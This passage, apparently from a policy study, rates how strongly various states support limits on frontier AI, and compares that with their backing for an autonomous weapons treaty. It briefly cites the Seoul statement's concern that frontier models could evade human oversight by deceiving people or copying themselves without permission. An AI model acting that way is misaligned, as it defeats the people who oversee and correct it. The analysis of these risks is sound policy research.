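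Ireland signed on the first day, alongside only 19 other countries, though it had more reason than most to hesitate. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic run much of their European business from Dublin, and a large share of Ireland's corporation tax comes from American multinationals. If governments followed their interests, we would expect Ireland to wait until others had signed.

Ireland still risked little, because the European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and Irish officials would not have to confront the companies themselves. In data protection, by contrast, the Irish regulator takes the lead on many of the largest technology companies because they have their European base in Ireland. Ireland also began its six-month presidency of the EU Council in July 2026. It both signed the Call and sponsored the weapons proposal during that term, which is more notable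 because governments holding the presidency usually avoid going further than the other members.

Martin may have signed because he wanted the international institution, or he may have agreed to the whole text because Norway and Finland asked and he saw nothing in it to object to. A speech defending the institution, or an Irish proposal for what it should do, would be much stronger evidence of support than his signature.

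Belgium is harder to place. It has recorded no position in its own name in any of the main frontier AI texts, so it is at level 0 on signatures. But it held the EU Council presidency in the first half of 2024, when member states gave final approval to the AI Act, so its ministers and diplomats chaired the last stage of work on the EU's binding rules for frontier models. As with the chairs of the weapons talks, this role does not make Belgium a leader on the subject, but indifference is an unlikely reason for its absence from the Call. Belgium may also be among the half-dozen later endorsers not yet named, and one clear statement by a Belgian minister would move it up the scale.

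### Norway, the reverse case

Norway's leaders have been much more direct about frontier models than Austria's. At the Call's launch, Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre said that governments had to get better control of the most advanced models (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, NRK, 2026). He thought this would take political action and clear expectations of the companies. He also said that development had to proceed at a pace that kept it under control, although none of the Call's three demands concerns pace.

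When NRK asked Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal like this would change, he admitted it was a fair question. He said Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic means available, because a few companies in a few countries conduct the frontier research. Norway has no frontier developer of its own to regulate, so it can only persuade others.

Norway supports regulating autonomous weapons but has left the lead to others. *The Political Landscape* cites a platform in which the government promises to take the steps needed to regulate their development, without saying whether those steps include a treaty. In Vienna, a Norwegian state secretary sat with Schallenberg and Tallinn on a panel called "Are we losing human control?". In September 2025, Norway joined the 42 states that accepted the Geneva group's draft as a basis for negotiations. However, it was not among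 the governments that tabled the first resolution in 2023 or the negotiating plan in 2026.

Norway and Austria lead on different causes, although the identity account would predict similar behaviour from two small, rich European countries with long records in humanitarian disarmament. Alliances probably explain part of the difference. Norway is in NATO, borders Russia and has a substantial arms industry, while Austria is neutral, so an ambitious weapons treaty could have greater drawbacks for Norway. Those factors do not explain why Norway took up frontier AI so energetically. Støre's personal interest and the July attack on Hugging Face seem more relevant to that than Norway's earlier work on landmines.

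The table places the four states by what they have said or signed in their own names. It leaves EU law aside.

| State | Level | Wording that supports it | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 4 (2 without the Call) | Call: "explore creating an international institution"; 2025 submission: language models could help people "manufacture weapons" | Joined after the launch and has argued for little of the Call in its own words |
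| Ireland | 4 (2 without the Call) | The same request in the Call; Bletchley's acknowledgement of serious risks | Rests on signatures |
| Belgium | 0 | None in the main texts | May have endorsed the Call later |
| Norway | 4 | The same request, in a text it launched itself | "Explore" commits it to very little |

Three of the four states are at level 4 because of the same sentence, so the scale makes them look more alike than they are. Norway asked other leaders to support that sentence, while Austria and Ireland only had to agree to it.

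### What the AI Act already requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. Anyone who places such a model on the EU market must document how it works, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold meant to catch the largest models of its time. Developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the act set August 2026 as the start of enforcement by the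 Commission.

This covers much of what the Call asks for, but only within the EU.

| Request in the Call | Rule in the AI Act | What the act leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Developers must evaluate models with systemic risk | Developers do not need approval before release |
| Independent evaluation | The Commission can appoint independent experts to examine a model | Outside evaluation is not automatic |
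| Shared incident reports | Developers report serious incidents to the AI Office | Governments outside the EU have no right to the reports |
| International institution with capability thresholds | The EU has its own threshold, based mainly on computing power | Nobody outside the EU takes part in setting it |

The act is stronger than the Call in one important respect. Unlike the Call, it lets the Commission demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model, and fine a developer that refuses. But the act applies to models on the EU market, and it is less clear how far it covers a model that an American company uses only inside its own laboratories, where the Hugging Face attack began.

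The AI Act counts as a limit on frontier AI under the definition used here, and ambassadors from all 27 member states endorsed it in February 2024. If that endorsement counts as a national position, Belgium rises from level 0 to level 3. But every other EU member also reaches at least level 3, including Estonia and Poland, which oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons. So although the act is very important for regulating frontier AI, it provides almost no evidence about whether states that champion a weapons treaty are more willing to regulate frontier AI.

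### One EU position and 27 governments

Under EU law, once the EU has adopted common rules on a subject, only the EU can conclude international agreements that could affect those rules. Austria therefore could not join a frontier AI treaty on its own if the treaty overlapped with the AI Act. It has much more freedom to act on weapons, because national security remains the responsibility of member states and the act does not apply to military AI. Austrian diplomats would therefore probably say more about weapons than about frontier models even if they cared equally about both.

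EU members still have reason to take national positions on frontier AI. Signing the Call does not conclude a treaty, and 12 EU members signed it despite having the AI Act. They also asked for things the EU cannot create alone, above all an international institution and incident reporting between governments. An Austrian or Belgian minister could reasonably say that Europe already has mandatory testing, but not that it has verification in California or Beijing.

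The EU's common statements are much milder than its law. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), which a Commission official delivered on behalf of all member states at the UN's July talks, described frontier AI as reaching capabilities unimaginable only months or weeks earlier. The official presented this mainly as an opportunity, and promised more supercomputers, more data centres and an "AI-first approach". He also warned that people could use AI to probe power grids for weaknesses, and said recent frontier developments showed the need for timely information-sharing. He asked for no mandatory testing, thresholds or new institution. On its own, the statement would reach level 2 at most.

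Eleven weeks later, eight of the member states he had spoken for were on the Call's launch list, as was the president of the Commission. One possible explanation is that the attack on Hugging Face, which came after the July statement, changed minds. Another, which may also be true, is that some governments already wanted more in July but accepted weaker language so that the others would agree.

Governments have disagreed before. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the models underlying products like chatbots and argued for codes of conduct instead. France in particular had a promising developer, Mistral, to protect. All three accepted the final act, and France and Germany have since signed the Call. The dispute is not visible in the joint position of 2024.

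Austria's position on autonomous weapons is easy to distinguish from a common EU position, because Austria openly campaigns for a treaty that Estonia and Poland reject. On frontier AI, the differences are harder to see. Norway has no EU statement to rely on in UN talks and must either speak for itself or stay silent, which may be one reason its position is so clear. EU members can be just as outspoken if their leaders want to be, as Finland has been. Belgium's absence from the Call could mean that its government is satisfied with the AI Act, or that it has doubts about an international institution. Only a Belgian government statement on the Call itself would make the reason clear.

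## Official statements: Costa Rica, Mexico and Brazil

Costa Rica, Mexico and Brazil reach level 2 on the scale because each has acknowledged severe risks from AI without proposing a specific rule for developers. Costa Rica comes closest to treating weapons and civilian AI as a single subject. Brazil's president criticizes AI companies much more sharply than Austrian ministers do, but he objects mainly to their power. Mexico's place on the scale depends on one signature from 2024. None of the three belongs to a bloc like the EU, so they cannot assume that a shared law already governs the models their citizens use.

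### The Belén conference

On 23 and 24 February 2023, the Costa Rican government and FUNPADEM, a local NGO, held a conference on autonomous weapons in Belén, Costa Rica. It was the first regional meeting of governments on the subject, according to *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. Nearly every Latin American and Caribbean state took part, and 13 other states sent observers. Just before the conference, Costa Rica's vice minister for multilateral affairs, Christian Guillermet-Fernández, told campaigners that his government wanted to move forward "right now" (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

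The resulting Belén Communiqué committed its signatories to work together to urgently negotiate a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. Their reasons were compliance with international law, ethics, and preventing the social and humanitarian harm that autonomy in weapons could cause. All three concern weapons, so states could endorse the communiqué without taking a position on civilian AI. Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* points out that the communiqué set no roadmap for reaching a treaty but made it normal for governments to work on the subject outside the CCW. That mattered most to Caribbean states, many of which have never joined the CCW.

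Article 36 counts 33 states that endorsed the communiqué, while the ICRC counts 32. Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* also gives 33 but says that only 29 countries from the region attended, so a few presumably endorsed it without being there. The region has 33 UN members, so the higher figure would mean that all of them endorsed it. Endorsement therefore doesn't show which governments were keen and which went along with their neighbours. Hosting the conference is better evidence of Costa Rica's commitment.

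The Ibero-American Summit, which brings together Latin American leaders and those of Spain, Portugal and Andorra, endorsed the Belén communiqué a month later. In September 2023 Costa Rica told the General Assembly that, in line with the communiqué, it would submit a resolution on autonomous weapons with Austria and Mexico. Although Austria has led these resolutions ever since, the plan to submit one stemmed partly from the communiqué.

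At least 32 governments in the region endorsed a call for a weapons treaty, yet none of them is among the 24 named signatories of the Call for Control. If concern about autonomous weapons easily led to concern about frontier models, at least a few would probably have signed. But the organisers of the Call may not have invited the whole region, as Costa Rica did.

### Costa Rica's case for governing AI

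Over three years, AI became a much larger part of Costa Rica's speeches to the General Assembly. In 2023 Costa Rica used one sentence to ask for new governance frameworks on cyber security, cybercrime and AI, then turned to the weapons resolution. A year later it wanted governments to agree on frameworks for AI "in both military and civilian spheres". It said these frameworks had to regulate autonomous systems with "transformative capabilities" that operate without human intervention.

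This speech comes closer than any other Costa Rican statement to requesting limits on frontier AI. People who fear losing control of frontier models worry about powerful systems that act without a human, and the word "civilian" shows that Costa Rica did not mean only weapons. The speech also described the Global Digital Compact, a set of UN commitments on technology that governments had adopted that month, as key for AI research and development and not just for applications. This could mean that Costa Rica wants rules to cover AI laboratories, or equally that it wants more countries to have them.

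However, Costa Rica didn't say which systems it meant, what the frameworks should require or who would enforce them. Level 2 seems the fairest rating, because Costa Rica described severe harms a year later. A generous reader could rate the passage at level 4, as a request for binding limits, and a strict reader could rate it at level 1, as a general statement about governance.

In September 2025 Costa Rica's foreign minister, Arnoldo André Tinoco (2025), listed the governance of AI as one of three great challenges to the UN's mission, alongside nuclear weapons and the "triple planetary crisis" of climate change, pollution and biodiversity loss. He warned that AI could enable cyberattacks that paralyse critical infrastructure, and that it could divide the world into those who have access to it and those who do not. He then introduced autonomous weapons as "one application of AI that deserves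 special attention", whereas Austria's diplomats usually start with weapons and mention civilian AI in passing, if at all.

His remedies for autonomous weapons and for the rest of AI differed much more than his descriptions of the problem. For weapons, he wanted a binding treaty with prohibitions before 2026. For the rest of AI, he pointed to a new UN scientific panel and a global dialogue, neither of which can impose requirements on developers. Costa Rica therefore treats the two issues as related but supports different policies for them.

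Costa Rica seems willing to restrict civilian industries. In the same speech, André Tinoco called for a "precautionary pause" on deep-sea mining and a binding treaty on plastic pollution that would cover the whole life cycle of plastics. He did not request a similar pause in frontier AI development, which would have been level 5. One possible reason is that the harm from seabed mining is easier to picture for a country with long coastlines and a large tourist industry. Another is that Costa Rica's work on the AI panel was about to produce results, and the country had little to gain by alarming those that would have to cooperate with it.

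### Costa Rica as a go-between

That work began in November 2024, when the president of the General Assembly asked ambassadors Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor Gómez Hernández of Spain to lead negotiations on the panel and the dialogue. The panel was modeled on the UN's climate panel, according to Envoy's *Can the U.N. save us from the AI reckoning?* Member states adopted the result by consensus in August 2025, and André Tinoco called the consensus "a milestone in itself".

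Costa Rica's work as a facilitator shows that it thought AI governance deserved the time of its most senior diplomat in New York. The modest result is not evidence that Costa Rica wanted something modest, because a facilitator has to find wording that 193 governments can accept. Spain did the same job for the same process, and its prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, was later on the launch list that the President of the Republic of Finland published for the Call. No Costa Rican leader was on that list. EU membership may explain Spain's signature better than its work as a facilitator does.

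Chan is also a good test of the institutional account, which predicts a link between the two causes where one official handles both. She was as well placed as anyone at the UN to carry arguments from one debate to the other. In May 2025, while still leading the talks on AI governance, she spoke as chair of the First Committee at the opening of the UN's consultations on autonomous weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists her among the first speakers.

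In the First Committee that October, Chan-Valverde (2025) warned that AI posed "unprecedented risks" to international peace and security, and repeated the foreign minister's points about disinformation, cyberattacks and human control almost word for word. The only remedy she named was the weapons treaty. This is weak evidence that she wanted nothing more, since the committee deals with disarmament and would have been an unusual place to propose tests for chatbots. Another Costa Rican statement that month listed the use of AI in nuclear command and control, also a military matter, among emerging technological risks.

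Putting one person in charge of both subjects produced a shared vocabulary but not yet a shared set of demands. The arrangement may not have lasted. By August 2026 Chan Valverde (2026) was speaking at an arms trade conference as head of disarmament at the foreign ministry, a title that does not obviously cover civilian AI.

Other parts of the government treat AI as an economic issue. The science ministry's national AI strategy (MICITT, 2025) lists the OECD, UNESCO and the Inter-American Development Bank among its contributors. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, said that every government had to consider AI in its economic planning, according to *Costa Rica Minister Hails India as AI Reference Point*. UN staff in the country stress access. In *What AI Could Mean for Learning, Farming, Healthcare and Jobs*, the UN Development Coordination Office warns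 that some Costa Ricans could lose the use of public services they cannot afford or navigate online, and recommends cheap tools that run on everyday devices.

Costa Rica presents itself much as the identity account would predict. André Tinoco told the Assembly that "small States lead through action", and listed the AI panel alongside his country's work on explosive weapons, the ocean and women's rights. Frontier AI would be a natural next cause for a government that sees itself this way. However, the foreign ministry speeches quoted here show how Costa Rica saw AI before the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, which helped to prompt the Call.

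### Mexico's long record and single signature

Mexico has the oldest disarmament tradition of the three. It hosted the negotiations on the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which made Latin America and the Caribbean a zone free of nuclear weapons. Its diplomat Alfonso García Robles shared the 1982 Nobel Peace Prize for his work on disarmament. In 2014 Mexico hosted the second international conference on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons. It is also a party to all three later weapons bans.

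Tlatelolco resembles a possible AI agreement more closely than the landmine ban does. It let its parties keep civilian nuclear technology, subject to inspection. States without nuclear weapons wrote the rules and eventually persuaded all five nuclear powers to join a protocol promising to respect the zone. Costa Rica still cites nuclear-weapon-free zones as proof that binding commitments can provide security, though it complains that nuclear powers have not ratified all the zones' protocols or have attached reservations.

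The precedent fits frontier AI poorly. A region can keep warheads off its territory, but a user in Mexico City can access a frontier model in an American data centre, and that model can affect Mexican banks or power stations. A frontier-AI-free zone would therefore not protect the region unless the countries with AI laboratories also accepted limits.

Mexico has mostly acted with other countries on autonomous weapons. It worked with Costa Rica and Austria on the 2023 resolution and joined the seven-state proposal for negotiations in 2026. Automated Decision Research recorded at least five Mexican statements at the expert group's session in March 2026, while Costa Rica was not among the 26 most active countries. The arguments in the texts Mexico has supported concern the law of war, ethics and the need for a deadline. A government could hold all of these views without having an opinion on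 whether developers should test models before releasing them.

Mexico's main link to frontier AI limits is the ministerial statement it signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The signatories warned about chemical and biological weapons, and also recognised that severe risks could come from a frontier model's ability to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The Belén Communiqué does not describe loss of control this specifically.

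The statement still reaches only level 2, because it sets no thresholds or red lines. Mexico signed it in the last months of Andrés Manuel López Obrador's presidency. His successor, Claudia Sheinbaum, took office in October 2024, and the statement does not commit her government to ask for anything stronger.

Mexico is not among the 24 named signatories of the Call for Control, but it may have endorsed it later, which would raise its rating from level 2 to level 4. A Mexican speech asking for mandatory testing or red lines would be better evidence than a signature, because Mexico would have chosen what to ask for. Until its position is clearer, level 2 is a minimum and should not be taken as a sign of reluctance.

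### Brazil and the power of AI companies

Brazil has done more of the daily work on the weapons treaty than Costa Rica or Mexico. It delivered the joint statements of 2025 and 2026, and the 2025 statement also went to the parties' annual meeting as a working paper from 44 states. Brazil was one of five countries that spoke at least ten times at the March 2026 session. The joint statements it delivered asked for negotiations within the CCW, while Costa Rica looked for a route outside the Geneva talks.

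President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva has been just as active on AI, but on different grounds. On 22 September 2026, the day after the Call's launch, he told the General Assembly that a few technology companies were promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN and its new scientific panel. He said that failing to regulate big technology companies and AI would be "an unforgivable historical omission", according to China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

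People who worry about frontier models also object to a race, because developers in a hurry may test less. Lula may have had this in mind, but the rest of his argument was about power. Brasil de Fato's *Na ONU, Lula critica bets e escala 6×1* (2026) took its headline from his charge that "techno-oligarchs" want neoliberalism without rules, and reported that he also attacked online betting and the six-day working week. Alongside these targets, AI looks like another industry that has escaped democratic control.

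He took a similar position in earlier speeches. In *Speech by President Lula*, Lula da Silva (2024) complained that a handful of companies and countries were becoming an oligopoly of knowledge. In a 2025 speech transcribed by Rev, he promised to build "multilateral governance" to reduce AI's risks, but he also mentioned bills to increase competition in digital markets and attract data centres. On another occasion, he said that AI could fuel hate speech, disinformation, child pornography and violence against women, according to the news agency ANBA. These harms are serious, but they give a government little reason to single out frontier models, because cheap and widely available models can cause all of them.

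This is an argument for technological sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to build, run and regulate its own technology without depending on foreign suppliers. That goal can conflict with limits on frontier AI. A Brazilian government that wants its own advanced models may not want a rule that makes them harder to build, and the data centres it hopes to attract would probably belong to the companies that Lula criticises. On the interest account, a country in this position would keep quiet. Brazil has not signed the Call, as far as the published names show, but its president has spoken out.

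France supports both technological sovereignty and limits on AI. In the same debate, President Emmanuel Macron said that every region should develop its own computing power and language models, and that countries had to be able to audit these models "rather than depend on a handful of private actors". France joined the Call the next day, so Brazil's similar wish for its own technology cannot by itself explain its absence.

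A better explanation may be Lula's insistence on the UN. In the speech ANBA reported, he mentioned other international AI initiatives and said none could replace the UN's universality for "multilateral, inclusive, and development-oriented" governance. Norway and Finland wrote the Call and collected signatures from leaders they knew, which is the kind of process he distrusts. The Call's content should trouble him less, because it asks UN members to build on existing international mechanisms. He also applies his principle of universality more strictly to AI than to weapons, since Brazil leads weapons negotiations in a forum that a third of UN members have not joined.

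Brazil's AI bill, which the Senate passed in December 2024, is more specific than the country's speeches. It follows the EU's risk-based approach. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk would have to document their tests and the dangers they could not remove, and companies would have to report serious incidents to the authorities. The bill would also prohibit autonomous weapons, but it exempts systems built solely for national defence, which removes much of the prohibition's effect.

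Brazil stays at level 2, which it reached by signing the Bletchley Declaration. The Senate's vote shows what duties senators would accept for companies operating in Brazil, but the foreign ministry does not have to seek the same rules abroad. If the government asked other countries for those duties, Brazil would be at level 3. Lula's statements are forceful, but on their own they would put Brazil closer to level 1 because he has described the culprits in much more detail than the danger.

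### Rejection, support in other words, or deference

| State | Level | Wording that supports it | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica | 2 | 2024: frameworks for autonomous systems with "transformative capabilities"; 2025: "unprecedented risks" | Names no test, threshold or enforcement |
| Mexico | 2 | Seoul statement: frontier AI could pose severe risks, including by evading human oversight | One signature, under the previous president |
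| Brazil | 2 | Bletchley's acknowledgement of serious risks; 2026: "a race with no ethical boundaries" | Lula's own warnings are mostly about corporate power |

There is little sign that any of the three rejects limits on frontier AI. The best evidence that Brazil does is its absence from both the Seoul statement and the named signatories of the Call, together with Lula's view that only the UN should make the rules. But Lula wants rules, and objects only to where governments make them. Donald Trump, by contrast, rejected international control of AI in a speech on the same day as Lula's. China Daily reported that he dismissed it as a "globalist scheme" and promised to encourage the technology instead of restraining it.

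The evidence that these states support limits on frontier AI without using that term is strongest for Costa Rica. Its 2024 request calls for regulating civilian systems and refers to their capabilities, which are most of the elements of a frontier AI limit, but it doesn't propose an actual limit. Lula's demand for regulation is more forceful but less clear about its target. Breaking up large technology companies might satisfy him but leave their models no less dangerous. A testing rule that only the largest companies could afford might worsen the problem he complains about.

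The remaining possibility is that these states leave limits on frontier AI to countries with large laboratories. Mexico's record fits this best, because in Seoul it endorsed a text that Britain and South Korea had organised, and it is unclear from one signature whether it would have pushed for more. This reading is plainly wrong for Brazil, since Lula's complaint is that too few countries and companies decide. It also fits Costa Rica badly. Its government has asked for a pause in deep-sea mining and spent months bringing 193 states into a common discussion of AI, so it does not seem to think that only the countries that own a technology should set its rules.

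## Official statements: Sierra Leone and other African and Asian supporters

Sierra Leone probably signed the Paris Declaration because its president was at the meeting. Every government whose leader took part signed, and none of the other nine states leading on the weapons treaty had its leader there. In its own speeches, Sierra Leone had asked for access to AI, a say in its rules and limits on its military use, but not for limits on frontier models. South Africa and Kenya, which are not among the ten lead states, signed the more ambitious Call for Control on its first day. The Philippines has gone no further than acknowledging severe risks from frontier models, and Pakistan is missing from all the main texts.

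### The Freetown conference

On 17 and 18 April 2024, less than two weeks before the Vienna conference, Sierra Leone hosted ministers and officials from the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) to discuss autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *ECOWAS states adopt Freetown Communiqué* describes this as the first African meeting on the subject. In ECOWAS's *Communiqué of the Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspects* (2024), the delegates committed to supporting urgent negotiations on a binding treaty and working towards a common regional position. They feared that the weapons would become easy to copy and trade, and would reach criminal networks, terrorists and other armed groups.

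Sierra Leone has good reason to worry about small arms, because fighters in its 1991–2002 civil war relied heavily on smuggled ones. In *Statement by Mr. Franklyn Brima Fawundu*, delivered to the General Assembly's First Committee, Fawundu (2025), a senior foreign ministry official, spent much longer on small arms than on autonomous weapons. He supported a treaty on autonomous weapons but also wanted West African standards for their "procurement, transfer, and deployment". Since it wants procurement standards, the government presumably expects some of its neighbours to buy these weapons and is not counting on a total ban.

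Sierra Leone also has a humanitarian record that fits the identity account. It ratified the nuclear ban treaty in September 2024, and Fawundu said it was proud to have done so. But its concern about armed groups is also a practical concern about its own security. This concern differs from fear of a stronger neighbour, because a treaty that restrained only national armies would do little about armed groups.

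President Julius Maada Bio opened the Freetown conference. In *Keynote Address by His Excellency Brigadier General (Retired) Dr. Julius Maada Bio*, Bio (2024) credited Costa Rica and the Caribbean states with encouraging his government, so the Belén conference had some influence in Africa. He limited his complaint to weapons, telling delegates that "our concern is not advanced technology and innovation". He also urged them to help shape global norms and not be "mere recipients, targets or beneficiaries of them".

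The delegates said civilian AI could support economic growth "if equitably developed and shared", but might otherwise deepen existing inequalities. The reasons given in the Belén Communiqué all concerned weapons, so the West Africans went further by raising access to technology. On frontier AI, however, this amounts only to level 1.

Their fear that terrorists could copy a drone's software would apply equally to some frontier models, though Bio did not make that connection in Freetown. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with enough computing power can run it and remove its safeguards.

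### AI in the Security Council and at home

Sierra Leone held an elected seat on the UN Security Council in 2024 and 2025, which gave it more opportunities to discuss AI than most small states have. According to the Council's record of a December 2024 debate, South Korea's delegate warned that future threats could come from AI "being out of human control". Sierra Leone's ambassador, Michael Imran Kanu, focused on more immediate dangers: biased systems, surveillance, the unchecked use of AI by armed forces, and disinformation in politically fragile countries.

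Kanu wanted clear international standards for military AI, with priority for human oversight. For civilian AI, he backed a global fund to help developing countries adopt the technology safely, and initiatives to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems. This is level 1 language, and he did not ask developers to test their models or report incidents.

However, Kanu treated safety and access as compatible. He argued that capacity-building should go beyond transferring technology and help countries build the expertise, laws and institutions to manage AI's risks. He saw the ability to regulate as one of the things his country lacked, whereas on the development-first account a poor state sees safety rules as a possible obstacle to access.

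Sierra Leone's diplomats also had a chance to hear the case for frontier AI limits in detail, 14 months before the Paris meeting. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (United Nations, 2025), a transcript of a Council debate that September, shows that Guterres repeated his call for a ban on autonomous weapons that operate without human control. The next speaker, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that AI might one day operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control" and that agreements between states would need ways to verify compliance.

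At home, Sierra Leone treats digital technology mainly as a means of development. Its National Innovation and Digital Strategy for 2019 to 2029 covers digital identity, public services and the digital economy. The government wrote it three years before the release of ChatGPT, so it does not indicate the country's views on frontier models. In Freetown, Bio cited the directorate behind this work as evidence that his government welcomed innovation, and promised "equitable access to technology".

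Different officials handle the two subjects, as the institutional account would predict. Bio said that Sierra Leone's mission in Geneva had led the work on the weapons conference. The UN's Economic Commission for Africa (UNECA) listed Sierra Leone's deputy minister of technical and higher education as an opening speaker at a consultation ahead of the UN's July 2026 dialogue on AI governance. But Bio himself opened the Freetown conference and took part in the Paris meeting. The institutional account allows for a link between the two subjects when a head of government takes charge of both, and Bio is the only leader of a lead state known to have done so.

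### An unusual guest in Paris

The Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) lists eight countries whose leaders joined President Macron on 9 November, and the same eight signed the declaration alongside France. The other lead states' missing signatures are therefore weak evidence of reluctance, although they could still have signed later.

Sierra Leone is the only government on the French list that neither belongs to the G7 nor had signed the Call for Control at its launch. The list gives no reason for Bio's presence. It includes only those who took part, so Macron may have invited other African leaders who declined.

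Bio's regional role is one possible explanation. In April 2026 he spoke at a security forum in Dakar as chair of ECOWAS (Bio, 2026, *Statement by His Excellency Dr Julius Maada Bio*). If Macron wanted an African leader who could speak for more than one country, Bio was a natural choice, though his one-year term may have ended by November. His government also had recent contact with Macron, as his information minister had joined Macron on a panel in Paris about disinformation and independent media (Sierra Leone's Ministry of Information and Civic Education, *Minister Chernor Bah Champions President Bio's Information Freedom Agenda*).

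Kenya had signed the Call and had good relations with France, but its president was not on the Paris list, so good relations with France cannot be the whole explanation. The Sierra Leone Telegraph's *Kenya and France pave the way for future-oriented partnerships for innovation* (2026) reported in April that the two countries were planning new partnerships before a summit on Africa.

The best evidence of what Bio wanted is the headline of a release from the Office of the President of Sierra Leone, *Sierra Leone’s President Julius Maada Bio Calls For Stronger Global Cooperation*, which probably concerns the Paris meeting. The headline calls for cooperation on "frontier AI security" and a "greater African voice in global governance". The call for a greater African voice is close to what he had told West African delegates in 2024 about shaping norms. The reference to frontier AI is new, because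 neither his Freetown speech nor Kanu's speech in the Council singled out frontier models. A headline is thin evidence, but it suggests that Bio wanted a say in the rules and did not sign only to please his host.

He may also have wanted some of what the declaration offers, such as early warnings about serious cyber incidents, which governments might share only with partners. The public repository that signatories agreed to set up is a weaker reason to sign. It could include test methods and results, which would help a country that cannot afford its own testing institute, but Sierra Leone could use it without signing.

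Another provision could matter to a country that only uses foreign models. In the Dutch government version of the declaration, policymakers recognise that laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders". If an American model disrupted Sierra Leone's banks, the people harmed would want a way to claim compensation from the developer. The declaration raises this issue but gives them no right to compensation.

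Investment is another possible motive. A week after the Paris meeting, Sierra Leone was due to host a West African summit to raise money for energy, food, minerals and digital projects (allAfrica's *La Sierra Leone abrite un Sommet ouest-africain, le 16 novembre* (2026)). A president looking for investors has reason to attend a meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but only the timing connects the two events.

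The signature puts Sierra Leone at level 3. The declaration also cites the Call for Control as part of the groundwork for cooperation, although Sierra Leone was not a named signatory of the Call. Costa Rica, another lead state that hosted a regional conference, has spoken more often about governing civilian AI but has signed less, so ranking the two by speeches would put Costa Rica ahead.

### South Africa and Kenya

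South Africa and Kenya support a weapons treaty mainly through the African Group, which told the Geneva expert group in 2021 that it wanted a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. Neither country qualifies as a lead state. Kenya has been more active on military AI in general and co-hosted the 2024 Seoul summit on the subject, which produced a non-binding blueprint.

South Africa's record fits the identity account well. The country dismantled its small nuclear arsenal around 1990 and has joined the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. On civilian AI, it has emphasized development more. During its 2025 G20 presidency, it set up a task force that linked AI to sustainable development and promoted an initiative to expand African countries' access to the technology. South Africa signed neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the Seoul statement, so the Call took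 it much further on frontier AI than its earlier record suggested.

Kenya had been involved for longer, having signed both earlier texts and become a founding member of an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024. It did not sign the Paris declaration, but the governments and companies that did cited the same network, under its new name, as a way to make test results more accessible to countries in different regions.

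Kenya also had more to lose than most African states. In 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a billion-dollar digital investment package there, including a data centre. Kenya still signed on the first day, asking for mandatory testing even though this might have bothered its investors. The United Arab Emirates signed that day too, and Microsoft later signed the Paris Declaration, so President William Ruto probably did not think he was taking much of a risk.

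Ruto and South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, are both on the launch list published by the President of the Republic of Finland. The text they signed covers both frontier risk and access, but Norway and Finland launched it, so the signatures do not show which issue mattered more to either president. Their governments' earlier choices suggest that Kenya is more involved in testing and South Africa is more concerned with access. Both countries reach level 4 through the request to "explore creating an international institution". An African proposal for what this institution should do would show their priorities much more clearly.

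### The Philippines and Pakistan

The Philippines and Pakistan both face a much stronger neighbour, and both want a treaty on autonomous weapons. Their support alone therefore cannot show whether fear or humanitarian identity matters more. Their records on other weapons are better evidence.

In December 2023, the Philippines hosted a conference in Manila on Indo-Pacific views of autonomous weapons. The Philippines could not realistically expect a regional call for a treaty like those from the conferences in Belén, Costa Rica, and Freetown, Sierra Leone, because its region includes several of the treaty's firmest opponents, such as Australia, India, Japan and South Korea.

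Chinese coast guard ships regularly confront Philippine vessels in the South China Sea. Fear of China could lead the Philippines to support a treaty in the hope of restraining a stronger navy. It could equally lead the Philippines to oppose one, because cheap autonomous boats and drones might help a weak navy defend its waters. Finland and the Baltic states left the landmine treaty for a similar reason, to help defend themselves against a stronger military.

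The Philippines belongs to all three earlier weapons bans, including the nuclear ban, even though it has had a mutual defence treaty with the United States since 1951. Japan, South Korea and Australia also rely on American protection, but none of them has joined the nuclear ban. The Philippines' view of itself as a humanitarian state therefore explains its position better than fear does, though the government may also want a treaty to restrain China.

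Pakistan is close to the opposite case. It called for a ban on autonomous weapons as early as 2013, yet it has nuclear weapons and belongs to none of the three earlier treaties. Its main rival, India, has a larger economy and armed forces, and opposes a treaty. The two countries attacked each other with drones during four days of fighting in May 2025. An arms race in autonomous weapons would probably favour India, so Pakistan has a strong security reason to want limits.

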